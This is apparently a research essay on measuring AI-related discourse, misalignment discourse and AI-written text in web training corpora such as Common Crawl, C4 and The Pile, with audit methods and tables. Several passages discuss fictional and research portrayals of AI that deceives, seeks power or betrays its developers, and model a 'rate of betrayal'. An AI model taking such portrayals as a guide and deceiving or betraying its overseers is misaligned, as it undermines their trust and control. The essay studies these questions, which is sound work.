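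*Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* (Hagar and Bandy, 2025) provides two datasets that would allow much better comparisons between sites. One gives statistics for each domain in 96 Common Crawl snapshots before any filtering. The other lists URLs, in a consistent format, from C4, CulturaX and RefinedWeb, an English web corpus with pages up to June 2023. Comparing the two shows what the builders of a corpus kept from a site and what they removed. Nobody seems to have done this for sites about AI.

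### A claim about WebText and The Pile

The forum post *Relevance of harmful intelligence data in training datasets* claims that WebText and The Pile differ in how much they contain about dangerous AI. It describes fine-tuning two models on the same texts, which taught them to say "activate oath" and shut down if their intelligence might harm people. One was GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI trained on WebText. The other was GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model that EleutherAI trained on The Pile.

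The writer then described four disasters to each model, such as malfunctioning industrial robots and trading algorithms that wreck the economy, and collected 75 responses to each. GPT-2 XL used the phrase in 63% to 97% of its responses, depending on the disaster, and GPT-Neo in 20% to 25%. The writer had expected the larger model to do better, and attributes the gap to WebText containing more accounts of how AI could cause harm, which would have made the instruction easier to learn.

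The post doesn't count AI-related text in WebText or The Pile. Its evidence for WebText is a search for "harmful artificial intelligence", apparently on Reddit, that found some thoughtful discussions. But WebText consists of pages that Reddit users linked to, so good Reddit threads don't show that WebText has good pages on the subject. The writer also admits not looking deeply into The Pile.

The Pile contains a larger imitation of WebText called OpenWebText2, which has about 17 million documents, compared with WebText's 8 million. The Pile includes it twice, so GPT-Neo probably trained on more pages of this kind than GPT-2 XL did, although they were only a tenth of its training data. The post's explanation could still be right if the share of such pages matters more than their number. But the two models also differ in size and training, and the writer developed the fine-tuning recipe on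 GPT-2 XL, so it may suit that model better. The result is not evidence about the contents of either corpus.

### How to make the comparison

The April 2019 crawl makes it possible to separate the effect of filtering from the effects of date and source. C4 consists entirely of pages from that crawl, and the second RedPajama corpus and FineWeb should each contain their own version of it. Any difference between the three versions in the share of AI-related text must therefore come from how their makers processed the pages. Comparing C4 with and without the word list goes further and isolates the effect of a single filter.

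An auditor could proceed as follows:

1. *Sites.* Draw up a list of AI-safety websites and add up their tokens in each corpus that records URLs. Divide each site's share by its share of the raw snapshot. If a forum makes up 0.001% of the April 2019 crawl and 0.0025% of C4, the filters multiplied its share by 2.5.
2. *Phrases.* Use infini-gram to count distinctive phrases, such as "HAL 9000" and "artificial superintelligence", in the four corpora that Liu and colleagues indexed. Divide by the corpus's size to get matches per billion tokens, and read some matches from each corpus. "Skynet", for example, is also the name of a family of British military satellites.
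3. *The blocklist.* Run the list of Tice and colleagues on a random sample from each corpus and compare the flagged shares with the figure for DCLM.
4. *Labels.* Have a language model judge topic, portrayal, stance and form separately in 100,000 random documents per corpus. People then check the documents it marks as misalignment discourse, along with a sample of the rest.

Only the last step could give an actual estimate. At the $0.0017 per document that Li, Zeller and colleagues paid, labelling 500,000 documents would cost about $850, plus the readers' time and extra for long texts. At a prevalence of 0.1%, each sample would contain about 100 relevant documents. That is just enough to distinguish a prevalence of 0.10% from one of 0.13%, so the comparison would miss smaller differences.

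The Pile already includes two random samples, its validation and test sets, each holding 0.1% of the data, or roughly 200,000 documents. Document samples of any of these sizes would be misleading for fiction, however. Of 100,000 random documents from The Pile's training mix, only about 140 would come from Books3, though its books account for 12% of the tokens. One more or one fewer robot novel in the sample would change the estimated token share by nearly 0.09 percentage points, almost as much as the whole category if its prevalence is 0.1%. The auditor should therefore sample books separately in both The Pile and Dolma.

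## Change in discussion of AI and its risks across Common Crawl snapshots

C4, The Pile and FineWeb differ in date, source and filtering, so comparing them reveals little about change over time. Common Crawl's snapshots are better for this because the organisation has used the same basic crawler software since 2013. But nobody seems to have published measurements of how discussion of AI, or of its risks, has changed across the snapshots. The existing growth figures come from studies of the news.

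### How to build a series

An auditor could follow a theme through the snapshots like this:

1. Choose snapshots at regular intervals, such as one every August.
2. Draw a random sample of pages from each.
3. Extract the main text and remove duplicates.
4. Label every sample with the same tool, version, prompt and cut-off.
5. Have people check some flagged and unflagged pages from each snapshot, because the tool's error rates may change over the years.
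6. Divide the corrected number of relevant pages by the number of pages in the sample, and do the same for tokens.

Common Crawl splits each snapshot into 100 segments, which makes sampling easy. Thompson (2024), in *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*, tested how closely the segments of four snapshots resembled the whole. He ranked file types by frequency in each segment and in the whole snapshot, and the correlation between the two rankings was between 0.85 and 0.97. One or two of the most typical segments can therefore represent a snapshot.

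The denominator in step 6 needs a definition, because a crawler can fetch the same URL several times. For example, a 2014 crawl had 2.64 billion page captures but only 1.72 billion distinct URLs (Thompson, 2017, *Pages versus URLs, and uniqueness of WAT file entries*).

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) tracks the share of educational text across FineWeb releases. It samples 10,000 passages from every release since 2015 and scores them with the model Hugging Face used to select text for FineWeb-Edu. The share of tokens that scored high enough for FineWeb-Edu averaged 8.3% before 2022 and 9.7% afterwards. Replacing the scoring model with one that identifies discussion of AI and its risks would produce the missing series for that topic, though at a prevalence of 0.1% the samples would have to be much larger.

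### How the crawl itself changes

Snapshots vary in size, so comparing them requires dividing by the size of each. The table draws on Common Crawl release notes, including Vaughan's *July 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs* (2025) and *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). New URLs are those that no earlier crawl had visited.

| Crawl | Pages | New URLs | New URLs per 100 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
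| November/December 2020 | 2.64 billion | 1.4 billion | 53 |
| July/August 2021 | 3.15 billion | 1.0 billion | 32 |
| July 2025 | 2.42 billion | 0.76 billion | 32 |
| June 2026 | 2.10 billion | 0.48 billion | 23 |
| August 2026 | 2.14 billion | 0.7 billion | 33 |

A theme that always made up 0.1% of pages would have had 3.15 million pages in the summer of 2021 and 2.10 million in June 2026. Counting only new URLs would distort the comparison more, since the number of new URLs rose by almost half between June and August 2026.

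Old pages also make sudden growth look smaller. Suppose the share of newly written pages that discuss AI jumps from 0.2% to 2%, and a third of a snapshot is newly written. If the share among older pages is still 0.2%, the snapshot's share rises to only 0.8%, so a tenfold rise among new pages appears as a fourfold rise in the snapshot.

The way Common Crawl chooses sites has changed too. Nagel (2023), in *Common Crawl*, describes three periods. Until 2012, the organisation ranked pages with its own software. It then used URL lists donated by the search engine blekko. Since 2017 it has ranked domains by harmonic centrality, which is high for domains that others can reach through few links. A domain's rank determines how many pages the crawler may take from it. In 2022, the limit was 35 million URLs for a top domain and 1,000 for the lowest-ranked ones. A time series that spans more than one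 period therefore compares samples that were chosen differently.

The mix of languages also changed between 2018 and 2022, with English rising from 44.0% to 46.6% of pages and Russian falling from 9.3% to 5.9%. The rise in English alone would increase the match rate of an English keyword list by 6%.

A site that never changes can seem to shrink across snapshots because Common Crawl's crawler visits pages less and less often if they rarely change. The number of pages fetched in one crawl can therefore be far below the number it has collected from the site (Common Crawl, 2026). An essay on AI risk from 2014 may be absent from most later snapshots while still online. In March 2025, Common Crawl also raised the size at which it cuts off a page from 1 to 5 mebibytes, so a novel published on a single page could take up more tokens after that date.

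### How a theme can double when nobody writes more

In this invented example, an AI forum has the same 10,000 posts online throughout, half of them about AI risk. When more websites link to it, its rank rises and the crawler collects 3,000 of its posts instead of 1,000.

| Sites | Share of pages about AI risk | Pages in earlier snapshot | Of which about AI risk | Pages in later snapshot | Of which about AI risk |
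|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI forum | 50% | 1,000 | 500 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| News sites | 0.5% | 100,000 | 500 | 100,000 | 500 |
| All others | 0% | 899,000 | 0 | 897,000 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |

The theme's share doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. Dividing by the number of pages doesn't help, because the snapshots are the same size. The auditor can instead hold the mix of sites constant:

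adjusted share = sum over sites of (site's share of the earlier snapshot × share of its pages in the later snapshot that are about the theme)

The adjusted figure here is 0.1% × 50% + 10% × 0.5% = 0.1%, so the rise disappears. This figure shows whether people were writing more about AI risk, but the unadjusted one is still the right measure of exposure, since a model trained on the later snapshot would get twice as much writing on the subject.

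### Fixed panels and page dates

A fixed panel applies the same idea by following a set of sites through every snapshot. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) used a panel of sites that had been popular throughout the period to track which ones turn AI crawlers away. A panel has to consist of sites because pages rarely recur. Thompson reports less than 0.4% overlap between the 2019 and 2023 snapshots he used.

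Enough sites recur across snapshots to track a fixed panel of them over time. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026) models 51 crawls from 2020 to 2025 as repeated draws from a changing pool of domains, and estimates that about 40% of the pool is a stable core that every crawl reaches. The core consists of well-linked sites, so a panel drawn from it would leave out most small hobby sites and any AI newsletter that started after the panel did. An auditor should therefore report the panel's figure next to the one for the whole snapshot. If only the whole-snapshot figure rises, the growth comes from new sites or from changes in what the crawler fetched.

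Dating pages by when they were written would avoid much of the trouble, but few pages have a reliable date. Thompson used the Last-Modified header, a date that a web server can send with a page, and found it on about 17% of pages. Of the pages with this header that were fetched on two days in September 2023, 70% had a time within three seconds of the crawl, presumably because the server had generated the page on request. That leaves about 5% of all pages with a useful date, and that date may only reflect a small correction.

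Another way to date a page is to look up when the Internet Archive first saved it, as Dodge and colleagues did for C4. This will become harder for recent news. Nieman Lab reported in *Over 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (2026) that publishers fear AI companies will take their articles from the archive. Many news sites put the date in the URL, which may be the best source for their pages.

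### Frozen and updated word lists

People increasingly refer to AI by product names. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, by the media-analysis firm Carma, covers 12,000 articles about AI from 2025, of which 36% featured ChatGPT and 19% DeepSeek. The list of search terms in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) contains "ChatGPT" and "Stable Diffusion" but not "DeepSeek", "Gemini" or "Claude". It also contains "A.I." but not "AI", and "A.I." would not match "AI" if the search takes full stops literally.

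An auditor should search every snapshot with two lists of search terms, one fixed before looking at any results and one kept up to date. The fixed list can miss texts that use only new names. The updated list finds them but may also match unrelated pages, and running it on snapshots from 2015 shows how often "Gemini" and "Claude" match pages about horoscopes and Monet. If the two lists give similar growth, the result does not depend on updating the vocabulary.

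At first, news articles rarely named a chatbot without also mentioning AI. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, found that only 209 of 6,055 articles, or 3.5%, mentioned ChatGPT but not AI. This may be more common on forums, where people can assume that readers know what Claude is.

Text around the article was a bigger problem for news. After removing duplicates, Ryazanov and colleagues had 10,580 English articles, but 43% mentioned AI only outside the body, for example in the page's markup. Pew Research Center (2025) likewise found that, of the news pages its respondents visited that contained an AI-related term, most mentioned AI only in passing, sometimes in a sidebar. A 2015 article that the crawler fetches again in 2024 can therefore match because of a link to a 2024 story about AI. Step 3 of the method should remove most such matches.

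### Measured growth in the news

Ryazanov and colleagues collected articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites that don't require a subscription, covering the six months before and after the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Attention to AI rose tenfold in the later period, and the articles associated AI more closely with danger. They found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, and didn't adjust for how much the sites published overall, but neither is likely to explain a tenfold rise within a year.

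News coverage of AI had grown before. Ryazanov and colleagues cite one study in which about 40% of mentions of AI between 1991 and 2018 came from 2018, and another that found a decline after that year. Coverage therefore seems to come in waves, which snapshots taken every few years could easily miss.

*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that, in the Swedish press, articles on short-term AI risks increased most after ChatGPT's release and those on long-term risks increased more modestly. Most articles made no core argument about risk. Text about systems that escape control may therefore have become a smaller share of writing about AI even as the amount of it grew.

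There seem to be no comparable growth figures for 2025 or 2026. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* collected 12,385 articles on AI risks from 105 news sites in six countries, and Carma's sample covers 2025, but neither shows a trend. There also seem to be no published counts for LessWrong and other specialist forums. Some of the growth on the web since 2023 will be AI-generated text.

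### Sites that block the crawler

A website can list the crawlers it doesn't want in its robots.txt file, and Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, obeys it. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) examined these files for 14,000 domains behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. According to the summary of its results in *terms.txt* (2026), the share of tokens restricted to AI crawlers rose between April 2023 and April 2024 from almost nothing to more than 5% across the three corpora, and to more than a quarter for the best-maintained domains. These figures overstate the loss to Common Crawl, because a site counted as restricted if it fully blocked any one of several AI companies' crawlers, even if it still admitted CCBot.

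News sites block Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, much more often than other sites do. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found that 9.5% of the million most visited websites blocked it. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a tracker run by the news industry standards body IPTC, shows that 41.3% of 504 news publishers block it, the highest share for any AI crawler. Tobitt (2026), in *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training bots*, reports that 79% of nearly 100 leading British and American news sites blocked at least one AI training crawler, compared with 58% of 106 sites in a February 2024 analysis.

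The mix of news that remains has also changed. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4% of the outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check rated high for factual reporting blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. Between FineWeb's 2020 and 2025 releases, the share of tokens from highly rated sources fell from 0.46% to 0.26%.

Blocking crawlers can make a growing theme seem to shrink. Suppose that news sites supply 5% of a snapshot's pages and 40% of its AI discourse, and that blocking removes 41% of their pages. The snapshot loses about 16% of its AI discourse but only 2% of its pages, so the share of AI discourse falls by about 15% even if people write as much about AI as before.

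Nobody seems to have measured whether sites that discuss AI leave Common Crawl faster than similar sites that don't, and there are no published blocking rates for AI-safety forums. Fiction may be affected too, since Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that over 14% of entertainment sites blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with 4% of shopping sites. An auditor could check directly whether forums are leaving. Since 2016, Common Crawl has kept the robots.txt files it fetches, and *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets* describes a public index that can be queried for the number of pages captured from each host. If a forum's page count falls while its robots.txt still allows CCBot, the forum has probably not opted out, although some sites block crawlers by other means.

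The web-services company Cloudflare announced that from 15 September 2026 its default settings would block AI training crawlers on pages with advertisements, according to Digiday's *Media Briefing*. If that includes Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, many news pages could disappear from the crawl at once, which could further disrupt a time series built from its snapshots.

Past snapshots may also change. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) describes a letter in which a trade body demanded that Common Crawl delete its members' articles from existing datasets. Common Crawl had already agreed to remove the *New York Times*, though *The Atlantic* reported in November 2025 that the newspaper's articles were still available. If such removals go ahead, an auditor who repeats a count on the 2019 snapshot may get a lower figure, so each count should include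 the download date.

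## Assistant dialogue and text written by AI models

Since ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, chatbots have written a growing part of the text that later language models train on. One careful estimate is that AI had written or edited about a quarter of the longer pages in Common Crawl by August 2026. Only a small part of that text is assistant dialogue, and no one seems to have published a count of such dialogue in any open corpus.

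AI-written text gets into a corpus in three ways, which counts often merge:

- *Transcripts.* Someone pastes a conversation with a chatbot into a blog or forum.
- *Unlabelled pages.* Someone has an AI write or revise a web page, such as a product description, and publishes it without mentioning the AI.
- *Added chat data.* The corpus builders mix in conversations themselves, often ones that a language model wrote.

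Chatbot transcripts are the most direct evidence a model gets of how an AI talks, because they identify the speaker as an AI. A model trained on many of them can learn how an AI answers questions, refuses requests and describes itself. But people are more likely to share a chat if the chatbot said something funny, wrong or alarming, so the transcripts on the web probably make chatbots look worse than they are.

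When a page isn't labelled as AI-written, a model probably learns its style as ordinary prose. Visokay and colleagues expect that, in the extreme, future models would write less like people and more like earlier models. The habits of current chatbots may have spread mainly through instruction tuning, a form of post-training, though. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) compares model-written text with human reference corpora. The phrase "a testament to the" occurs 163 times per million words in the models' English and never in the human collection. It is common in instruction-tuned models from several companies but rare or absent in base models. A plausible explanation is that developers tune their models on the output of other models.

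Added chat data may have the strongest effect per token, since it has the same format as a finished chatbot's conversations and developers can repeat it. Model-written text is already routine in training, and Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) call it "a standard component" in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*. But much of it is rephrased web text rather than conversation, so a corpus's share of synthetic text doesn't give its share of dialogue. Added chat data should be the easiest of the three kinds to count if the builders list their sources.

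### How to find transcripts

An auditor can search for signs that a text is a transcript, but each sign finds only some of them.

| Sign | What it finds | What it misses | What else it matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special codes that separate the turns in chat data | Published chat datasets and raw logs | Chats that people copied from a website | Programming guides that explain the codes |
| Speaker labels, such as "Assistant" and a colon | Pasted chats that kept their labels | Chats with other labels or none | Interviews, plays and customer-service logs |
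| Stock phrases, such as "as an AI language model" | Refusals and disclaimers | Ordinary helpful answers | Careless unlabelled pages, and articles that mock the phrase |

Searching for stock phrases can miss most of the dialogue. If 3% of transcripts contained a given phrase and a search for it found 300, the corpus would hold about 10,000 transcripts. An auditor who read only those 300 might conclude that AI assistants refuse most requests.

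Such phrases also come and go as developers release new models. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tracked 27 words and phrases that AI models favour, such as "delve" and "tapestry", on pages published after ChatGPT's release. Their combined rate rose from 11.9 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 28.2 in late 2025, then fell to 26.0 in 2026. Over the same period, the share of pages that a detector flagged as AI-written kept rising, so a fall in the use of a stock phrase is weak evidence that there is less AI-written text.

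*What's In My Big Data?* reports a "high prevalence" of synthetic content in its ten corpora, but most of it can't be chatbot output, because C4 and The Pile are older than ChatGPT. Anyone could use infini-gram to count the phrase "as an AI language model" in Dolma in less than a second.

### Visokay and colleagues' sample of 5.1 million pages

Visokay and colleagues estimated how much of Common Crawl AI had written or edited, using all 71 snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026. They counted a page as eligible if the crawler had captured it successfully and a program could extract at least 500 characters of main text, which is about 80 English words. This left 58% of all captures. They then sampled as follows:

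1. They ranked the domains in each snapshot by PageRank, a measure of how many other well-linked domains link to a domain. It can be read as the share of time that someone who followed links at random would spend there.
2. They divided the ranking into six tiers. The top one has only about 900 domains, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, while the lowest contains 90% of all domains.
3. They aimed for 20,000 domains per snapshot, including every domain in the top tier, and drew random pages from each.
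4. They weighted the results by the number of eligible pages of each kind in the whole snapshot, so that the extra pages from central sites didn't distort the total.

The sample contained 5.1 million pages from about 506,000 domains. The team ran two AI-text detectors on it, Open Pangram and Binoculars. Open Pangram is a small language model that its developer fine-tuned on labelled examples of human and AI writing. Binoculars, which needs no labelled examples, measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, since AI text tends to be more predictable than human text. The team ran Binoculars only on pages with English text because it caught just 15% of AI text in other languages.

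The table shows the share of English-only pages that each detector wrongly flagged as AI-written. The pages are from the 30 snapshots taken before 2022, when AI had written almost no web text.

| Pages from before 2022 | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| .com | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 500 to 900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| At least 1,800 characters | 5.9% | 1.3% |
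| Most central sites | 7.9% | 3.8% |

Comparing .com with .edu using Open Pangram alone would therefore show a difference even if neither contained any AI text. To check that these flags were errors, Visokay and colleagues ran a stronger commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

Measuring how much AI text the detectors miss is harder, because nobody has a labelled sample of AI-written web pages. The team therefore tested the detectors on four collections. On one collection of fully AI-written English text, each detector caught about 72%. On texts co-written by people and an AI, Open Pangram caught 94% and Binoculars 34%. In languages other than English, Open Pangram caught 36%.

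A statistical model then estimated the prevalence and the error rates together, for each combination of language, length, tier and domain ending. It applies the same reasoning as the Rogan–Gladen correction, but to many groups and two detectors at once. These are the model's estimates for August 2026:

| Eligible pages | Share that AI wrote or edited |
|---|---|
| All | 23.6% |
| Most central sites | 11.6% |
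| Least central sites | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| 50 to 149 words | 15.2% |
| At least 300 words | 30.2% |

The overall share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then. The two least central tiers hold 71% of the eligible pages and account for 79% of the increase since December 2021. They consist mostly of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. National news outlets, which publish much of the writing about AI, are mostly in the middle tiers. But the study didn't sort pages by subject, so it doesn't show how much of the writing about AI comes from AI.

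### How firm the 24% is

The published 95% interval, 22.9% to 24.4%, understates the real uncertainty. A detector may flag more pages after 2022 because the web contains more AI text or because the detector makes more mistakes on human text, and the data can't fully separate the two. Visokay and colleagues assume that each detector's error rates shifted once, after 2021, and then stayed constant. Under that assumption, 15 versions of the model gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. With no shift, the estimate was 27.7%, but that version fitted the data much worse. In a smaller pilot, they let the false-positive rate drift continuously, and the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. The data could not distinguish the two kinds of drift.

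The estimate also rests largely on one detector, Open Pangram, because the model estimates that Binoculars misses most AI text on real web pages. In the latest snapshots, Binoculars flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged. The figure would be at least a third if Open Pangram were mostly right and Binoculars worked as well as it did on the test collections. The low detection rate for Binoculars is plausible, since web pages and newer AI models differ from the test texts.

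The estimated increase in the share of pages that AI wrote or edited is probably more reliable than the estimated share itself. The model puts the increase since December 2021 at 21.7 percentage points, which implies that the share was already about 1.9% then, a year before ChatGPT. The check with Pangram 4 suggests that the true figure was close to zero. Other errors could make the estimate too low. For example, the model assumes that the two detectors make independent mistakes, but they tend to miss the same AI texts.

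The "wrote or edited" category is also broad, and a flagged page may be mostly a person's work. In one test collection, the Pangram detectors flagged at least a quarter of the documents in which AI had written less than a quarter of the text.

### Why the figure doesn't carry over to a training corpus

Developers don't train on all pages with at least 500 characters. According to Su, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CC*, the model-based filters behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM remove 90% of the data. Suppose an English corpus starts from the August 2026 snapshot, where 32.8% of pages are AI-written or AI-edited, and its filter keeps 10% of the other pages:

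| Share of AI-written pages that the filter keeps | AI-written share of the corpus |
|---|---|
| 5% | 20% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 20% | 49% |

Filtering could raise or lower the share of AI-written text. A quality classifier may score such text highly because it is fluent and tidy, but much of it is probably advertising copy for small businesses, which an educational filter should reject. FineWeb's developers looked for signs of AI-written text in their data, and a passage quoted in verylazyminer's forum thread *FineWeb* describes a "steep increase" in a proxy for it in recent crawls. The developers wondered whether that text was one reason those crawls produced good models, but cautioned that their simple test couldn't settle it.

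The dates of a corpus's web snapshots affect how much AI-written text it contains at least as much as its filters do. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI had written or edited 7% of .com pages by early 2024. The first release of FineWeb came out that year and draws mostly on older snapshots, so it should contain little AI-written text. A corpus built mainly from 2026 snapshots could contain a lot. The share of tokens may also be higher than the share of pages, because long pages are twice as likely as short ones to contain AI text.

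### Why Pew's estimate is 10%

Bestvater and colleagues, working for the Pew Research Center, found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues' estimate for English-only pages a month later was more than three times as high. Both teams used Common Crawl and Open Pangram.

| | Pew | Visokay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 10,000 random pages from each of 49 snapshots | 5.1 million pages, with extra pages from central sites |
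| Languages | English | All |
| Minimum length | None stated | 500 characters of main text |
| Text scored | All body text | Main text without menus |
| Detectors | Open Pangram | Open Pangram and Binoculars |
| Correction for errors | None | Yes |

The minimum length probably explains the largest part of the gap. If 58% of English captures meet it and the rest contain no AI text, 32.8% of eligible pages equals 19% of all English captures. Correcting Pew's figure for detector errors narrows the gap slightly more. If Open Pangram wrongly flagged 1% of human pages, as it did in Pew's older snapshots, and caught 72% of AI pages, Pew's 10% would become about 13%.

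That leaves a difference of roughly six points. The Pew Research Center probably used a stricter cut-off, since it chose one to match a commercial Pangram model and flagged far fewer pages from before ChatGPT. Menus and other standard text on a page could also make the AI's style harder to detect. Visokay and colleagues estimate that Open Pangram would flag 13% to 19% of all English captures without text extraction. Pew's figure of 10% is below this range, although they write that the range "brackets" it.

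Pew checked its results by running 62,370 pages through the commercial Pangram 3.3. The two detectors agreed on 96% of pages, with a kappa of 0.61. Since the same company made both, they may make the same mistakes. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram 4, a later version of the commercial detector, tends to miss the same AI texts as Open Pangram.

In both studies, the share is rising quickly, and it is highest on .com sites and lowest on .edu and .gov sites.

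Higher figures in the press usually cover only new pages. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI authorship on 35% of pages in the July 2026 snapshot that were dated after ChatGPT's release, but only 10% to 15% of pages in a snapshot carry a date, and those pages aren't a random sample. Search Engine Journal reports that Graphite, a search-marketing firm, estimated that 49.9% of new English articles in early 2026 were mainly AI-generated. For a model trained on a whole snapshot, the relevant figure is the share among all pages, because the crawler collects old pages along with new ones.

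## The argument from prevalence to model dispositions

The amount of AI-related text in a corpus doesn't by itself show how a model trained on it will behave. Getting from one to the other takes an argument with four premises:

1. Text about AI shows AI systems behaving badly more often than it shows them behaving well.
2. A model learns this association in pretraining.
3. The assistant that the model plays draws on the association, because the model has learned that the assistant is an AI.
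4. Post-training leaves the association largely in place.

If all four premises hold, a corpus with more text about misbehaving AI should produce a worse-behaved assistant, other things being equal. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are, should give all four together a 24% chance.

### Does text about AI mostly show it behaving badly?

Nobody seems to have measured whether most descriptions of AI behaviour are negative. Tice and colleagues write only that models may pick up bad habits "if" most of these descriptions are negative. People who claim that most are usually point out that famous fictional AIs, such as HAL 9000 and the Terminator, are villains, and that much safety research describes systems that deceive or seek power.

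Most text about AI is probably mundane. Press releases, tutorials and product reviews either describe software working as promised or describe no AI behavior. If an auditor counts every positive review of a translation program as an example of AI behaving well, the good examples could easily outnumber the bad ones.

A defender of the argument can reply that a translation program never has the chance to betray anyone, so texts about one do not help predict what an assistant will do when it could deceive its developers. The relevant texts are those in which an AI has such a chance, and a story in which the AI does not take it is hard to sell. This reply makes the premise more plausible but narrows it to a much smaller category of texts, which nobody has counted either.

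### Two shares that predict different things

Audits usually report a category as a share of the whole corpus, whereas the argument depends on its share of AI discourse. The two are related:

share of corpus = AI discourse as a share of the corpus × misalignment discourse as a share of AI discourse

Suppose two corpora have 1 trillion tokens each, and one has ten times as much AI discourse as the other:

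| | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| AI discourse | 2 billion tokens | 20 billion tokens |
| Misalignment discourse | 0.6 billion tokens | 6 billion tokens |
| Misalignment discourse as a share of the corpus | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| Misalignment discourse as a share of AI discourse | 30% | 30% |

If the share of the corpus matters, a model trained on B should behave clearly worse. If the share of AI discourse matters, the two models should behave alike. The choice of remedy also depends on which share matters. A blocklist that removes 90% of B's AI discourse, regardless of what it portrays, cuts the share of the corpus to about a tenth but leaves the share of AI discourse at 30%. Adding 10 billion tokens about well-behaved AI systems hardly changes the share of the corpus but lowers the share of AI discourse to 20%.

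Because different portrayals of AI compete in training, the share of AI discourse probably matters more, but a model also needs enough examples to learn that AI characters differ from human ones. A simple formula shows how the two could combine:

expected rate of betrayal = (K × rate in stories about people + N × rate in stories about AI) / (K + N)

N is the number of stories about AI, and K is how many of them it would take to count as much as everything the model has learned about people. Suppose K is 1,000, people betray someone in 5% of stories, and AI systems do so in 50%.

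| Stories about AI | Expected rate of betrayal by an AI |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 28% |
| 10,000 | 46% |

The first tenfold increase triples the expected rate, and the second raises it by only two-thirds. Language models don't literally compute this formula, and nobody knows what K would be. But if learning works roughly like this, the amount of text matters most when there is little of it, and the proportion matters more as the amount grows.

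### Studies that link counts to behaviour

There is good evidence that models do better on things their corpus mentions often. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested models trained on The Pile on tasks such as arithmetic and unit conversion. The models were more accurate with numbers that are common in The Pile. In some cases, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the least common tenth. Because the study compares many numbers within one corpus, it doesn't depend on having many corpora to compare. However, common numbers may also be easier to calculate with. The gap has probably shrunk as well, since current models are much better at arithmetic. The study also measured accuracy, which is different from a disposition.

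The closest study of something like a disposition is about politics. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared three open models with the text that went into them:

1. They drew a random sample of 200,000 to 300,000 documents from each pretraining corpus.
2. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.
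3. It then judged whether the left- and right-leaning documents supported or opposed eight policies, such as a larger welfare state.
4. The team asked the trained models whether they agreed with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. They varied the wording and collected 2,160 answers per statement.
5. They gave each corpus and each model a score from −1 to 1 on every policy, and calculated how closely the two sets of scores matched.

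A corpus's score is the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing documents, divided by their sum. In the version of Dolma used for the OLMo 2 model, 32% of the political documents supported a larger welfare state and 4% opposed it, which gives a score of about 0.8. The score ignores how many documents discuss the policy, so it resembles the share of AI discourse, not the share of the corpus.

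| Model | Corpus | Left-leaning documents | Right-leaning documents | Correlation between corpus and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | Dolma | 4.2% | 1.5% | 0.88 |
| OLMo 2 | Dolmino (late pretraining) | 5.2% | 1.6% | 0.91 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 3.0% | 1.3% | 0.82 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 3.9% | 1.5% | 0.63 |

Ceron and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.87 when they included the post-trained versions of OLMo 2. Every correlation except Pythia's was statistically significant. But each correlation is computed from eight policies. If these were independent, a correlation of 0.87 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 0.98.

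The surplus of left-leaning documents is also less certain than it appears in the table. On news articles that people had labelled neutral, the classifier wrongly marked 14.1% as left-leaning and 5.5% as right-leaning, a ratio of 2.6 to 1. The ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents in the four corpora are between 2.3 and 3.1 to 1, so classification errors could account for much of the surplus. The team also checked which news outlets the documents came from and adjusted for the fact that most large American outlets lean left. After this adjustment, left-leaning documents still outnumbered right-leaning ones, but by less than two to one.

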